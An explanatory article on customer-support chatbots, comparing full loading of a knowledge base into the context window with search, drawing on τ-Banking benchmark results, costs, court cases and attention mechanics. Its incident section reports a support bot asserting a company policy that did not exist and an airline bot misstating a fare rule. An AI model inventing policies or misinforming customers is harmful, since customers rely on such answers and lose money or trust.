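# Why loading all product documentation into a chatbot's context window does not make it answer by the script

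## Context windows, company documents and what a scripted answer requires

A customer-support chatbot is a program that answers customers' questions in ordinary language, usually on a company's website or in its app. Many now run on a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This training gives the model plenty of general information about refunds but nothing dependable about a particular company's policy. The company has to supply its own product descriptions, policies and procedures, which together make up its knowledge base.

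A common approach, full loading, puts the entire knowledge base in the model's context window in every conversation, with an instruction to answer from it. If the documents are complete and correct, this makes the information available to the model. Whether the model uses the information and whether it behaves the same way each time are separate questions that need their own evidence. Builders who choose full loading often conflate these questions with availability, expecting the approved answer every time because it is somewhere in the text.

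### What the model receives on each turn

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. *What is a long context window?*, Gartenberg's explainer from the launch of Google's Gemini 1.5 model, describes tokens as the smallest building blocks a model processes, such as part of a word or of an image. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, documents and the conversation all count towards it, and often the reply does too. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, made up of at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output.

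The operator's instructions for how the model should behave go into the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation. Meincke and Terwiesch (2025) call it the most useful tool for steering a chatbot in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs*, a Wharton School guide for executives. Builders write it in ordinary sentences, such as an instruction never to discuss prices.

In the simplest design, the model retains nothing between messages. Ordinary software around it keeps the transcript and rebuilds the input on every turn. The system prompt comes first, followed by the company's documents, the conversation so far and the customer's newest message. If the bot can look up orders, the software inserts those records as well. The model then generates a reply, and the software adds it to the transcript.

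Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a 300-page rulebook comes to roughly 120,000 tokens. Suppose the system prompt takes 2,000 tokens, each customer message 50 and each reply 200. By the customer's fifth message, the model receives about 123,000 tokens. The rulebook makes up more than 97% of them, and the customer's messages make up about 0.2%. The one paragraph of the rulebook that answers the question may be no longer than what the customer has written.

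The main alternative is retrieval, which gives the model only a few passages from the documents. As Meincke and Terwiesch describe it, the builder breaks the documents into pieces and stores them in a database. When a question comes in, the software compares it with all the pieces and passes the closest matches to the model. The system prompt and the conversation stay the same.

### Why builders load everything

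Retrieval adds a search step that can fail before the model answers. If a customer asks to "get my money back" and the relevant rule is under "cancellation charges", the search may return a page about gift cards instead. It may also find the general rule but miss an exception forty pages later. The model then answers from incomplete material, and nothing in its input shows that a passage is missing. Loading all the documentation avoids this problem because every rule and exception is in the input, however the customer phrases the question.

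Full loading is also easy to set up. The builder does not have to run a database or decide how to split the documents, and when a policy changes, somebody replaces the file. A small team can build a plausible demonstration in an afternoon, and the first dozen questions will probably get good answers.

Until fairly recently, context windows were too small for many companies to load all their product documentation. In January 2025 Meincke and Terwiesch warned that overloading the system prompt with company information could degrade responses and was often impractical within the available window. Space is now much less of a problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 with a window of 1,050,000 tokens, the same size as its predecessor's, according to the product listing TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released eight days earlier, has a window of 1,000,000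 tokens, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a window of the same size, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026). By Anthropic's rule of thumb, a million tokens is about 2,500 pages, which is more than many companies have written about their products.

The advertised maximum does not always apply. Anthropic's help page lists Claude Fable 5 at 500,000 tokens in its chat product and one million in its coding tool, so a builder has to check the limit for the service in use. Price can also lower the practical limit. OpenAI charges double the input rate for the whole request once a GPT-6 Astra prompt passes 272,000 tokens. Below such thresholds, sending the same documents repeatedly has become cheap because providers can store text they have already processed and charge much less to reuse it. At the rates in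 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the 120,000-token rulebook costs about 96 cents to send fresh and about 2.4 cents to reuse.

Vendors encourage the approach as well. Google Cloud's developer guide *Long context* advertises "near-perfect retrieval (>99%)" across Gemini's million-token window. "Retrieval" here means finding something in the model's own input, not the search step described above. The figure is relevant to whether a model can locate a rule, but it doesn't measure how often the model then applies the rule correctly in a conversation with a customer, which is what a company with a script needs to know.

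### Facts, procedure and exact wording

A scripted answer is one whose facts, steps or wording the company has fixed in advance. These are different requirements, but companies often cover all of them with one instruction, "follow the documentation".

A fact is a value or condition that the answer must get right, such as a $25 fee, a two-year warranty or a discount that excludes sale items. The phrasing can vary as long as the content stays correct. A procedure sets what has to happen and in what order, such as verifying a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Reading the final message is not enough to check that the bot followed a procedure, because the message can be courteous and accurate even if the bot skipped a step. When exact wording is required, as with a disclosure approved by the legal department, even a good paraphrase is a failure.

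Sometimes the law sets the procedure. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California will have to try to connect customers who are stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). "I'm connecting you now" is a suitable reply from the chatbot, but the business complies only if it then tries to make the connection in time or calls the customer back.

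Consider a shop with three rules for refunds. Cancelling after dispatch costs $25. Staff must confirm the customer's identity before they issue any refund. And every refund message must contain the sentence "Your refund will reach your original payment method within 10 business days." A customer who has cancelled after dispatch asks whether she can have her money back and what it will cost her. Here are three answers that a bot might give:

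| What the bot does | Fact | Procedure | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the $25 fee, includes the required sentence and issues the refund without an identity check | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Confirms her identity, includes the required sentence and names a fee of $20 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Confirms her identity, names the $25 fee and adds that the money should arrive "in about two weeks" | Pass | Pass | Fail |

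A reviewer who skims these conversations might approve all three answers. The third is true, because ten business days are about two weeks. The first is the most dangerous for the shop, but it contains no errors, so it would pass a test that compares the bot's statements with the rulebook.

The company also wants the bot to do all of this every time. Suppose the bot gets each of the three elements right in 98% of conversations, and its errors on the three are independent of one another. It would get all three right in about 94% of conversations (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98). With 5,000 refund conversations a month, nearly 300 customers would get an answer that breaks the script. A builder who tries the refund question once will most likely see a correct answer and conclude that the bot works, so judging reliability takes repeated runs.

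### Why a document influences an answer without binding it

The rulebook in the window does not work like a database from which the bot copies entries. A language model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the entire input and whatever it has already written of the reply. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and the model computes the next set. The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product:

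P(reply | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × P(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The rulebook is part of the input to this calculation. Suppose the model has written "The cancellation fee is $" and has to continue. Without the rulebook, the probability might be spread over 10, 20, 25, 50 and many other amounts. With the rulebook in the window, the probability of "25" might rise to 99%. This large increase is why full loading works as well as it does. The remaining 1% is spread over other continuations, which may come from patterns in the training text, a different fee in the rulebook or a figure the customer has mentioned.

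Small error rates matter most for exact wording, because every token has to be right. A model that is nearly always right at each step can still fail noticeably often over a full paragraph. Suppose a disclosure is 60 tokens long and the model gives the approved token a probability of 99% at each step. The chance of reproducing the whole disclosure is then 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%. At 99.9% per token, it rises to about 94%. These figures are illustrative, and a capable model with clear instructions to copy a short passage may well do better.

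Builders can influence how the software picks tokens through a setting called temperature, where the provider offers it. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the most probable tokens, and a high one spreads it more widely. Meincke and Terwiesch recommend a low, more deterministic setting for tasks such as calculating the dose of a medicine. A low temperature makes replies to the same input vary less, but when the most probable token is wrong, it makes the mistake more regular. Customers also seldom send identical input. One writes "refund pls" and another writes three angry paragraphs, and these differences in wording change the token probabilities.

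Instructions in the system prompt have the same limitation. An instruction such as "Always state the $25 fee" is more text in the input. It makes the desired reply more likely, often much more likely, but it cannot block a reply that breaks the rule. A conventional program that inserts the fee from a price table cannot show any other amount in that position unless somebody changes the table or the code.

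### What wrong answers have cost companies

The best-known case of a company paying for its chatbot's mistake concerns Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt booked flights at the ordinary price, applied for the discount within a week and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

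Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

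The decision is narrower than some retellings suggest. The tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, so it did not hold that every wrong answer makes a company liable. Air Canada also argued its case poorly, relying on the terms of its tariff without producing the relevant part. A company that could document careful testing would have a stronger defence, although *Moffatt* leaves open whether that would be enough.

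In the second incident, a support bot cited a company policy that did not exist. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the startup Anysphere, were losing their login sessions when they switched between devices. Some wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", the bot, saying that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. The technology news site eWeek quoted the supposed rule as "one device per subscription as a core security feature". *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in Fortune, described how the story spread among developers, some of whom reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and wrote that the company was looking into a bug behind the logouts.

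Both incidents show the harm that wrong answers can do, but neither is evidence that long inputs cause them. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Moffatt's conversation took place nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bot may not have used a modern language model. Goldman's article does not describe how Anysphere built its bot or which documents the bot had. The public record does not show whether the airline bot's input included the correct bereavement policy, and a missing policy would need a different fix from one the bot had but failed to use.

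On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that connection. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements" and rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. According to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026), Google will challenge the judgment and has described the case as one of isolated errors.

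Unlike a support dispute, the Munich case involved harm to the businesses that the summaries described, not to customers who had relied on an answer. But in both decisions, a link to the correct information did not excuse the false statement beside it.

It is less certain how widely courts will adopt this reasoning. *Moffatt* comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind courts in other countries. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the lawyers Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) wrote in October 2026 that no reported South African case had tested the issue for a chatbot. They nevertheless expect the company that deploys the bot to be liable, because South African law already recognises negligent misrepresentation and its consumer legislation prohibits misleading statements. They add that the exposure may extend to AI systems run by outside service providers,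 so a company that buys its support bot from a vendor may still be liable for the bot's answers.

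## Choosing how the documents reach the model

Agent search is a third way to get a company's documents to the model, besides full loading and retrieval. It gives the model a search tool, so the model writes its own queries and can search again when the conversation changes. A fair comparison must keep the documents, tasks and model the same and vary only the route. Shi, Zytek and colleagues ran such an experiment in March 2026, in *τ-Knowledge*. It is still the most direct evidence on how a support bot behaves with all the documentation in its context window.

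### A simulated bank and its customers

The experiment takes place in τ-Banking, a simulation of customer service at a fictional bank. The bank's knowledge base has 698 documents and 194,562 tokens, just under 500 pages by Anthropic's rule of thumb. Some documents describe products, including their fees, interest rates and withdrawal limits. Others explain internal procedures, such as handling a dispute or replacing a lost card. Language models wrote most of the text from a structured list of products and rules, and people then edited it.

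In each of the 97 tasks, a language model plays a customer, following instructions about who the customer is, what they want and when to reveal each detail. The bot talks to this customer and changes the bank's records through tools, software functions for actions such as looking up an account or ordering a card. Fourteen tools are available from the start. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under names that end in arbitrary digits, so the bot cannot use one until it has read the document that names it. An average task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

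One task closely resembles a support script. A customer wants to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's procedure requires the bot to check for pending disputes, pending replacement cards, the age of the account and any unpaid balance. This customer owes $75 and has to pay it first. The bot must then check whether the bank has tried to keep this customer within the past year, ask why the customer is closing the card and log the reason. Because the customer objects to the fee and has held the card for more than two years, the bot should offer to waive the fee for a year. It must enter the waiver with the correct expiry date.

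When the task ends, software compares the bank's database with its correct final state. A missing log entry, a wrong date or an unrequested action fails the whole task. The test is therefore strict about facts and about any step of a procedure that is recorded in the database. It hardly checks exact wording, so a bot could garble a required disclosure and still pass.

Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each one could be solved using its listed documents. Annotators also read 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task.

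### Full loading against search

In the full-loading condition, the entire knowledge base sat in the system prompt. The search conditions left it out and gave the bot a way to look things up:

- Embedding search turns every document and every query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It returns the ten documents whose numbers are closest to the query's.
- Keyword search, here with a standard formula called BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It also returns ten.
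- Terminal search stores the documents as files in a folder. The model types commands to list, search and open them.

All of these are forms of agent search, because the bot could search any number of times. A simpler retrieval system searches once, using the customer's message as the query. In two other conditions, the bot received either exactly the documents the task required (the gold documents) or no documents.

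The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed, with every model set to reason at length before replying.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Full loading | 11.9 | 11.1 | 8.8 | not tested |
| Embedding search (two versions) | 23.5 and 24.7 | 12.9 and 12.9 | 18.6 and 18.6 | 18.3 and 19.6 |
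| Keyword search | 24.5 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 17.8 |
| Terminal search | 25.5 | 15.7 | 20.6 | 24.7 |
| Gold documents | 32.7 | 33.3 | 36.3 | 39.7 |

Full loading was clearly better than providing no documents. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each passed only about half as many tasks with everything loaded as with any kind of search. Gemini 3 Pro scored only two to five points lower with full loading than with search, and a two-point gap could easily be chance in a test of 97 tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score with gold documents, but its context window was too small for full loading.

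GPT-5.2 did better with fewer than half of the necessary documents in a shorter input than with all of them among hundreds of others. Shi and colleagues measured the share of the documents required for a task that entered the model's input at any point in the conversation. When GPT-5.2 searched for documents, this share was 43 to 46%, depending on the search method. Loading the full knowledge base raises it to 100% by definition, but GPT-5.2's success rate fell by half. With embedding search, GPT-5.2 made about 18 searches per task. At ten documents per search and 279 tokens per document, the results add up to some 50,000 tokens, about a quarter of the full knowledge base.

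Full loading also made success harder to repeat. GPT-5.2 passed only 2.2% of tasks on both of two attempts with full loading, against 16 to 17% with search. Divided by the single-attempt rates, these figures mean that a task passed once had about a 19% chance of being passed again with full loading, and a 66 to 69% chance with search. Gemini 3 Pro's single-attempt success rate barely fell with full loading, but the share of tasks it passed twice fell from 7 or 8% to 2.6%. For a company that wants the approved answer every time, this loss of consistency probably matters more than the change in average success rates.

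The full-loading figures have limits. They come from a side experiment that Shi and colleagues ran to check whether the unneeded documents acted as realistic noise. They don't report trying to find the best order for the documents or to tune the instructions for a very long prompt. GPT-5.2 is also known to decline steeply on inputs past 128,000 tokens, so a newer model might lose less. The search tests also allowed more searches than many companies' systems, which permit only one or two per question. A bot with that limit could do worse than the one in the table, which would narrow or close the gap between searching and full loading.

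### Finding the rule and applying it

The gold-document condition helps to separate failures to find a rule from failures to apply it, because the model receives only the documents it needs for each task. GPT-5.2 still failed 67% of the tasks in this condition and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 60%, and better delivery of the documents could not have fixed those failures.

Subtracting a route's score from the gold score gives a rough estimate of how many points are lost by using that route. GPT-5.2 lost 7 to 9 points with search and 21 with full loading. Gemini 3 Pro lost 18 to 20 points with search and 22 with full loading. Better document delivery could therefore improve both models' scores, but even the best delivery would leave most tasks unsolved.

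These differences probably overstate how much the surrounding text hurts performance, because providing only the gold documents also gives the model a hint. If the input contains a document on fee waivers and nothing on balance transfers, the solution is likely to involve a fee waiver, and no real customer supplies that clue. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from the hint rather than from removing the other text. The failures that remained despite the hint are a more reliable finding than the size of the improvement.

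How much the model reasons before replying also affects its score. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 passed 15.7% of tasks when given the gold documents, less than half its score with the same documents and more reasoning.

Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failed conversation and then grouped the explanations. The four groups they describe cover a little under half of all failures. The percentages pool every configuration, so they cannot show which errors are typical of full loading, but the groups illustrate the kinds of mistakes that remain when the problem is more than a missing document.

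The largest group, about 23%, combines inefficient searching with unwarranted assumptions. In one task, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, without naming a type of account. Many bots assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also describe referral programmes for other accounts. Loading all the documents would have removed the need to search, but it would not have prevented the assumption, because a model can have every programme in its input and still write only about cards.

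Products that depend on one another accounted for about 14.5%. In one case, a customer wants the highest possible interest on savings and is willing to open other products to get it. Some documents advertise a higher savings rate for people who also hold a particular credit card. Many bots recommended this combination, but other savings accounts had basic rates that were higher than the boosted rate. Full loading has the most to offer on this kind of task because the right answer depends on comparing every account, but the model still has to make the comparison.

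About 5% of failures came from doing things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects a request for a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so if a customer wants both, the bot has to request the higher limit before filing the dispute. Many bots instead followed the order in which the customer had asked. In a harder task, the customer asks to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. Closing the old savings account makes the customer ineligible for business checking. Closing the personal checking account leaves only an account that is 12 days old, and the new savings account requires one that has been open for 14 days. The bot therefore has to open both new accounts before closing the old ones. It can work this out only by combining rules from separate documents with the dates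 in the customer's records.

In the smallest group, about 4%, the bot took the customer's word for something it could have checked. In the example, the bot files a dispute and the system reports that the dispute is under review. The customer then claims the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many bots applied the credits, although the bank's procedure begins by looking up which disputes it has resolved.

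### Results since March 2026

Scores on τ-Banking have risen considerably since the test launched. *τ-knowledge*, an update from Sierra, the customer-service AI company that develops the test, covers 11 later model variants. Each could choose among keyword search, embedding search and a terminal. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 37.4%, up from GPT-5.2's 25.5% at launch. It passed 20.6% of tasks in all four attempts, up from 9.3%.

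Sierra attributes part of the difference to how the models search. Weaker models tended to search at the start and then rely on those results. Stronger ones searched again when the customer brought up something new. For example, they looked up the escalation procedure when a customer became frustrated. GPT-5.5's queries were also more precise than GPT-5.2's, so it needed about 9 searches per task instead of 19.

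The independent testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test. Around 1 December 2026, its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. These figures are not strictly comparable with those from March, because Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 1.0.1 of the test on 6 August and noted that scores on the evaluations it had updated rose slightly. But an increase from about a quarter of tasks to half is far too large to come from a small change in grading.

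It is harder to find out whether full loading has also improved. Sierra tested its 11 variants with search tools. Artificial Analysis lists one score per model, without separating out full loading. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report on an openly available model, used terminal search for the banking tasks. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a public implementation of the test, includes full loading as an option, with a warning that it needs a model with a large window and a generous usage limit, but publishes no banking scores. The full-loading figures for GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models appear to be the only ones available, so it would be a mistake to assume either that the penalty is unchanged or that it has gone.

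There is newer evidence on gold documents. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, ran five lighter models on the 97 tasks with gold documents and with embedding search:

| Model | Gold documents | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 52.7% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 46.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.1% | 5.2% |
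| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 20.8% | 7.3% |

Two of the gold scores beat the March record of 39.7%. Search cut every model's score by more than half, a bigger drop than GPT-5.2's in March, so poor document delivery can be the main problem for a cheap model. Lim and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, and they used a different model to play the customer and a small, basic embedding model for search, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison with the March table.

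Low scores on τ-Banking also do not rule out building a good bot for such a bank. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on building complete support bots for four businesses, including this bank, and compared the results with bots built by experts. The best AI builder's bots passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, and the experts' bots passed 82.2%. Banking made up 35 of the 53 building tasks. If all tasks count equally, the experts' banking bots passed at least 73%, even if their bots for the other businesses scored perfectly.

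But that takes real work. In Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues' (2026) *AppSci-Bench*, two people each built a bot for τ-Banking with a suggested limit of four hours and help from an AI coding assistant. Their bots scored 9% and 21%.

### The case for full loading

τ-Banking is close to a worst case for full loading. The knowledge base is large, the products resemble one another and a typical task requires a chain of correct actions. A company with a 40-page manual and customers who mostly ask about opening hours and warranties faces an easier problem.

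The best-known recommendation comes from Anthropic's September 2024 post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval*, which advised developers to put their whole knowledge base in the prompt, without retrieval, if it was smaller than 200,000 tokens. τ-Banking's knowledge base is just under that limit. Claude's context window was also 200,000 tokens at the time, so the threshold probably reflects how much text would fit rather than a test of how well the approach works at that size.

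*Don't Do RAG*, a December 2024 paper by Brian Chan and colleagues, argues for loading all the documents instead of using retrieval, whose usual technical name is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It proposes cache-augmented generation, in which the model processes all the documents once and the software saves the intermediate calculations for use with every later question. On two sets of reading-comprehension questions, this generally matched or beat retrieval, and it answered faster because there was no search. The largest collection tested had about 85,000 tokens, less than half as many as τ-Banking's, and the questions had short factual answers.

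In a broader comparison, published in July 2024 as *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, Zhuowan Li and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on several public collections of questions. All three did better on average with the whole text than with retrieved passages. But for more than 60% of the questions the two methods produced identical answers, and retrieval was much cheaper. Li and colleagues therefore suggested giving the model the retrieved passages first and sending the full text only if the model declares the question unanswerable from them.

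Tan Yu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in September 2024 with *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*. They kept the retrieved passages in their original order and varied how many the model received. As the number of passages grew, answers improved at first and then got worse. On one set of questions about long texts, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44 points with 16,000 tokens of retrieved text and 34 with its 128,000-token window filled.

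All of these experiments tested question answering with models that are now old. They provide good evidence about a bot that looks up facts in a moderately sized manual, but little about one that has to carry out a procedure. τ-Banking is much closer to that job.

A search can silently miss a rule. In τ-Banking, even the most thorough combination of model and search method retrieved only 62% of the gold documents. The misses matter most for questions that draw on many documents, because a search that returns ten at a time has to succeed repeatedly. With full loading, a wrong answer is easier to diagnose, because the reviewer knows that the rule was in the input as long as it was in the knowledge base.

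Full loading also saves the customer from waiting for searches. In *τ-Knowledge*, the median turn took 6.6 seconds longer with terminal search than with embedding search. The paper gives no times for full loading, and a very long input can also cause delays the first time the model processes it.

### What a conversation costs

Cost used to be the simplest objection to loading all the documentation, because the provider charges for the complete input on every call. Prompt caching has changed this by letting the provider reuse text it has already processed, at a lower price. It works only while the beginning of the input stays exactly the same, so the documents should come before anything that varies, such as the customer's name or the date. If somebody edits a document near the top, the provider has to process everything after the edit again. Cached text also expires when nobody uses it for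 a while.

Claude Fable 5.2's prices work out at about $8 per million tokens of fresh input and 20 cents per million tokens of reused input. Sending 195,000 tokens of documents costs $1.56 fresh and 3.9 cents from the cache. Over ten turns with one model call each, the documents alone cost:

- without caching: 10 × $1.56 = $15.60
- with caching, when this conversation is the first to load them: $1.56 + 9 × $0.039 = $1.91
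- with caching, when an earlier customer's conversation has already loaded them: 10 × $0.039 = $0.39

Some providers also charge extra for storing the text. A 25% surcharge would add 39 cents to the second figure. The conversation adds little to the cost unless it becomes very long or the model writes a lot.

A real support conversation usually needs more than one call to the model per turn. When the bot uses a tool, the software makes another call to send the model the result along with the entire input. Ten turns with ten tool calls therefore require 20 calls to the model, which raises the three figures to $31.20, $2.30 and $0.78.

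A bot could instead search once per turn, receive ten τ-Banking documents each time and keep them all in its input. If it also makes 20 calls, it collects nearly 28,000 tokens of documents by the end, some of which the provider has processed many times. Processing them costs about $2.23 without caching and $0.27 with it. Full loading therefore costs about 14 times as much as search when neither uses a cache, but less than three times as much when both do and the documents are already cached.

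For a company with 5,000 conversations a month and ten model calls in each, full loading costs $78,000 a month without caching and just under $2,000 if the documents are always in the cache. A busy support line will come close to the lower figure. A small shop with a few customers a day will pay the first-load price in almost every conversation, which comes to about $9,600 per 5,000 conversations.

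Search can be expensive too when the model searches a lot. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 cost between $1.00 and $2.15 per τ-Banking task with search and $0.24 with gold documents. Shi and colleagues did not report a cost for full loading.

Token counts depend on the model and on how the software formats the documents. Inspect Evals puts the same knowledge base at about 215,000 tokens, which would raise every full-loading figure by about a tenth. Providers also cap the number of tokens a customer may send per minute, and ten simultaneous conversations with everything loaded send roughly two million tokens in a single round of calls.

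Caching makes full loading cheaper and usually faster, but it does not shorten the model's input. The reused calculations represent the same 195,000 tokens, and the reply depends on them in the same way, so builders should expect no improvement in the answers.

### Combining the routes and testing the choice

Many companies will do best by always keeping in the prompt the documents that matter in nearly every conversation and having the bot search for the rest. Lim and colleagues tested something similar by adding three short guides, about 4,600 tokens in total, to the system prompt. The guides covered the bank's main procedures, the structure of a conversation and how to search the knowledge base.

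The guides lowered the average success rate by 2.7 points with gold documents and raised it by 3.1 points with embedding search. Neither change is convincing by itself, but the difference between them is statistically significant. This makes sense if the guides fill gaps left by the search and only add clutter when there are no gaps.

A bot can also store short rules drawn from its past mistakes. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) let a bot attempt each τ-Banking task four times. After a failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a brief rule for that situation, which it could look up later. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 24.8% of tasks with keyword search alone and 39.7% when it also had these rules. The gain comes from repeating the same tasks, so it is relevant mainly to recurring requests, which support departments get plenty of. The three researchers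 work for the company that develops the memory system they tested, but they have released their data.

A builder can run a small version of the March experiment before committing to a route. It takes perhaps 50 real requests with known correct outcomes, and somebody must mark the passages each answer depends on. The bot then handles every request several times with full loading, with search and with only the marked passages. If it does well with the marked passages but badly with full loading, the company should send less text or select it better. If it also fails with the marked passages, changing the route will not help much, and the builder has to examine the rules, the model or the software around it.

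## How length, position and look-alike passages affect what the model uses

A bot may answer correctly when given a few marked passages but wrongly when given the whole rulebook, even though both contain the rule. The difference comes from the text around the rule. Unrelated passages weaken the rule's influence on the reply, and passages that resemble the rule weaken it much more. The rule's position in the input can also matter, and some models do worse on a longer input even when the added part is blank.

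### How attention divides its weight

Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one token to another inside a language model. Suppose the reply so far is "The cancellation fee is $". To predict the next token, the model turns the current position into a list of numbers, the query, which represents the information it needs. Every token in the input has a key, a list of the same length that represents what the token offers, and a value, which holds the information it can pass on. The model compares the query q with each key k to give every token a score s, where d is the number of entries in the lists:

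sᵢ = (q · kᵢ) / √d

A function named softmax turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (sum of e^(s) over all tokens)

The model then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on. The weights always add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so each irrelevant token leaves a little less weight for the others.

In a toy example, one relevant token scores 10 and n irrelevant tokens score 0. Since e^10 is about 22,026 and e^0 is 1, the relevant token's weight is 22,026 / (22,026 + n):

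| Irrelevant tokens | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.92 |
| 20,000 | 0.52 |
| 200,000 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the relevant token still has about 22,000 times the weight of any other single token. But the other tokens together have 90% of the weight, so most of what the model passes on is irrelevant.

A look-alike token takes far more weight from the relevant token than ordinary text does. A token that scores 9 has a share of e^9, or about 8,100, so it takes as much weight as about 8,100 unrelated tokens. Adding five of these look-alikes to the 2,000 irrelevant tokens in the first row cuts the relevant token's weight from 0.92 to 0.34, and the five together take 0.63.

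Real models have many ways around this. They have dozens of layers, each with many attention heads that compute their own scores. A single head that picks out the fee may be enough if later layers pass it on. Training can also widen the gaps between scores. Raising the relevant token's score from 10 to 14.6 would restore its weight to 0.92 among 200,000 others, because e^4.6 is about 100. The toy example shows why longer inputs make the task harder, but not how often a particular model will fail.

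Adding documents may have no visible effect on accuracy when there are only a few. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 40 real search questions. When the passage with the answer always came first, accuracy hardly changed as the number of documents grew from 10 to 30. Changing that passage's position among 20 documents made more difference. The test used one model and a small sample, and most companies have far more than 30 documents.

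### When length alone does the damage

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from that of distraction. They took short problems that models usually solve and put the information needed for the answer at the beginning of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, programming and the very simple task of adding up three of 50 listed numbers.

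The first filler was a set of essays. The researchers separately tested whether the models could recite the information word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. On the adding task, its accuracy fell from 96% to under 40% within the first 7,000 tokens.

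Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank space, since essays might distract a model. Accuracy still fell, by as much as 48% for Llama on the adding task. When they moved the blank space before the information, so that the information was right next to the question, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20%. In one example, a model doing a short calculation after 25,000 blanks writes that x2 equals 100, then three steps later writes that it does not have the value of x2.

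In the last variation, they masked the filler so the model's attention skipped it. The percentages below show accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

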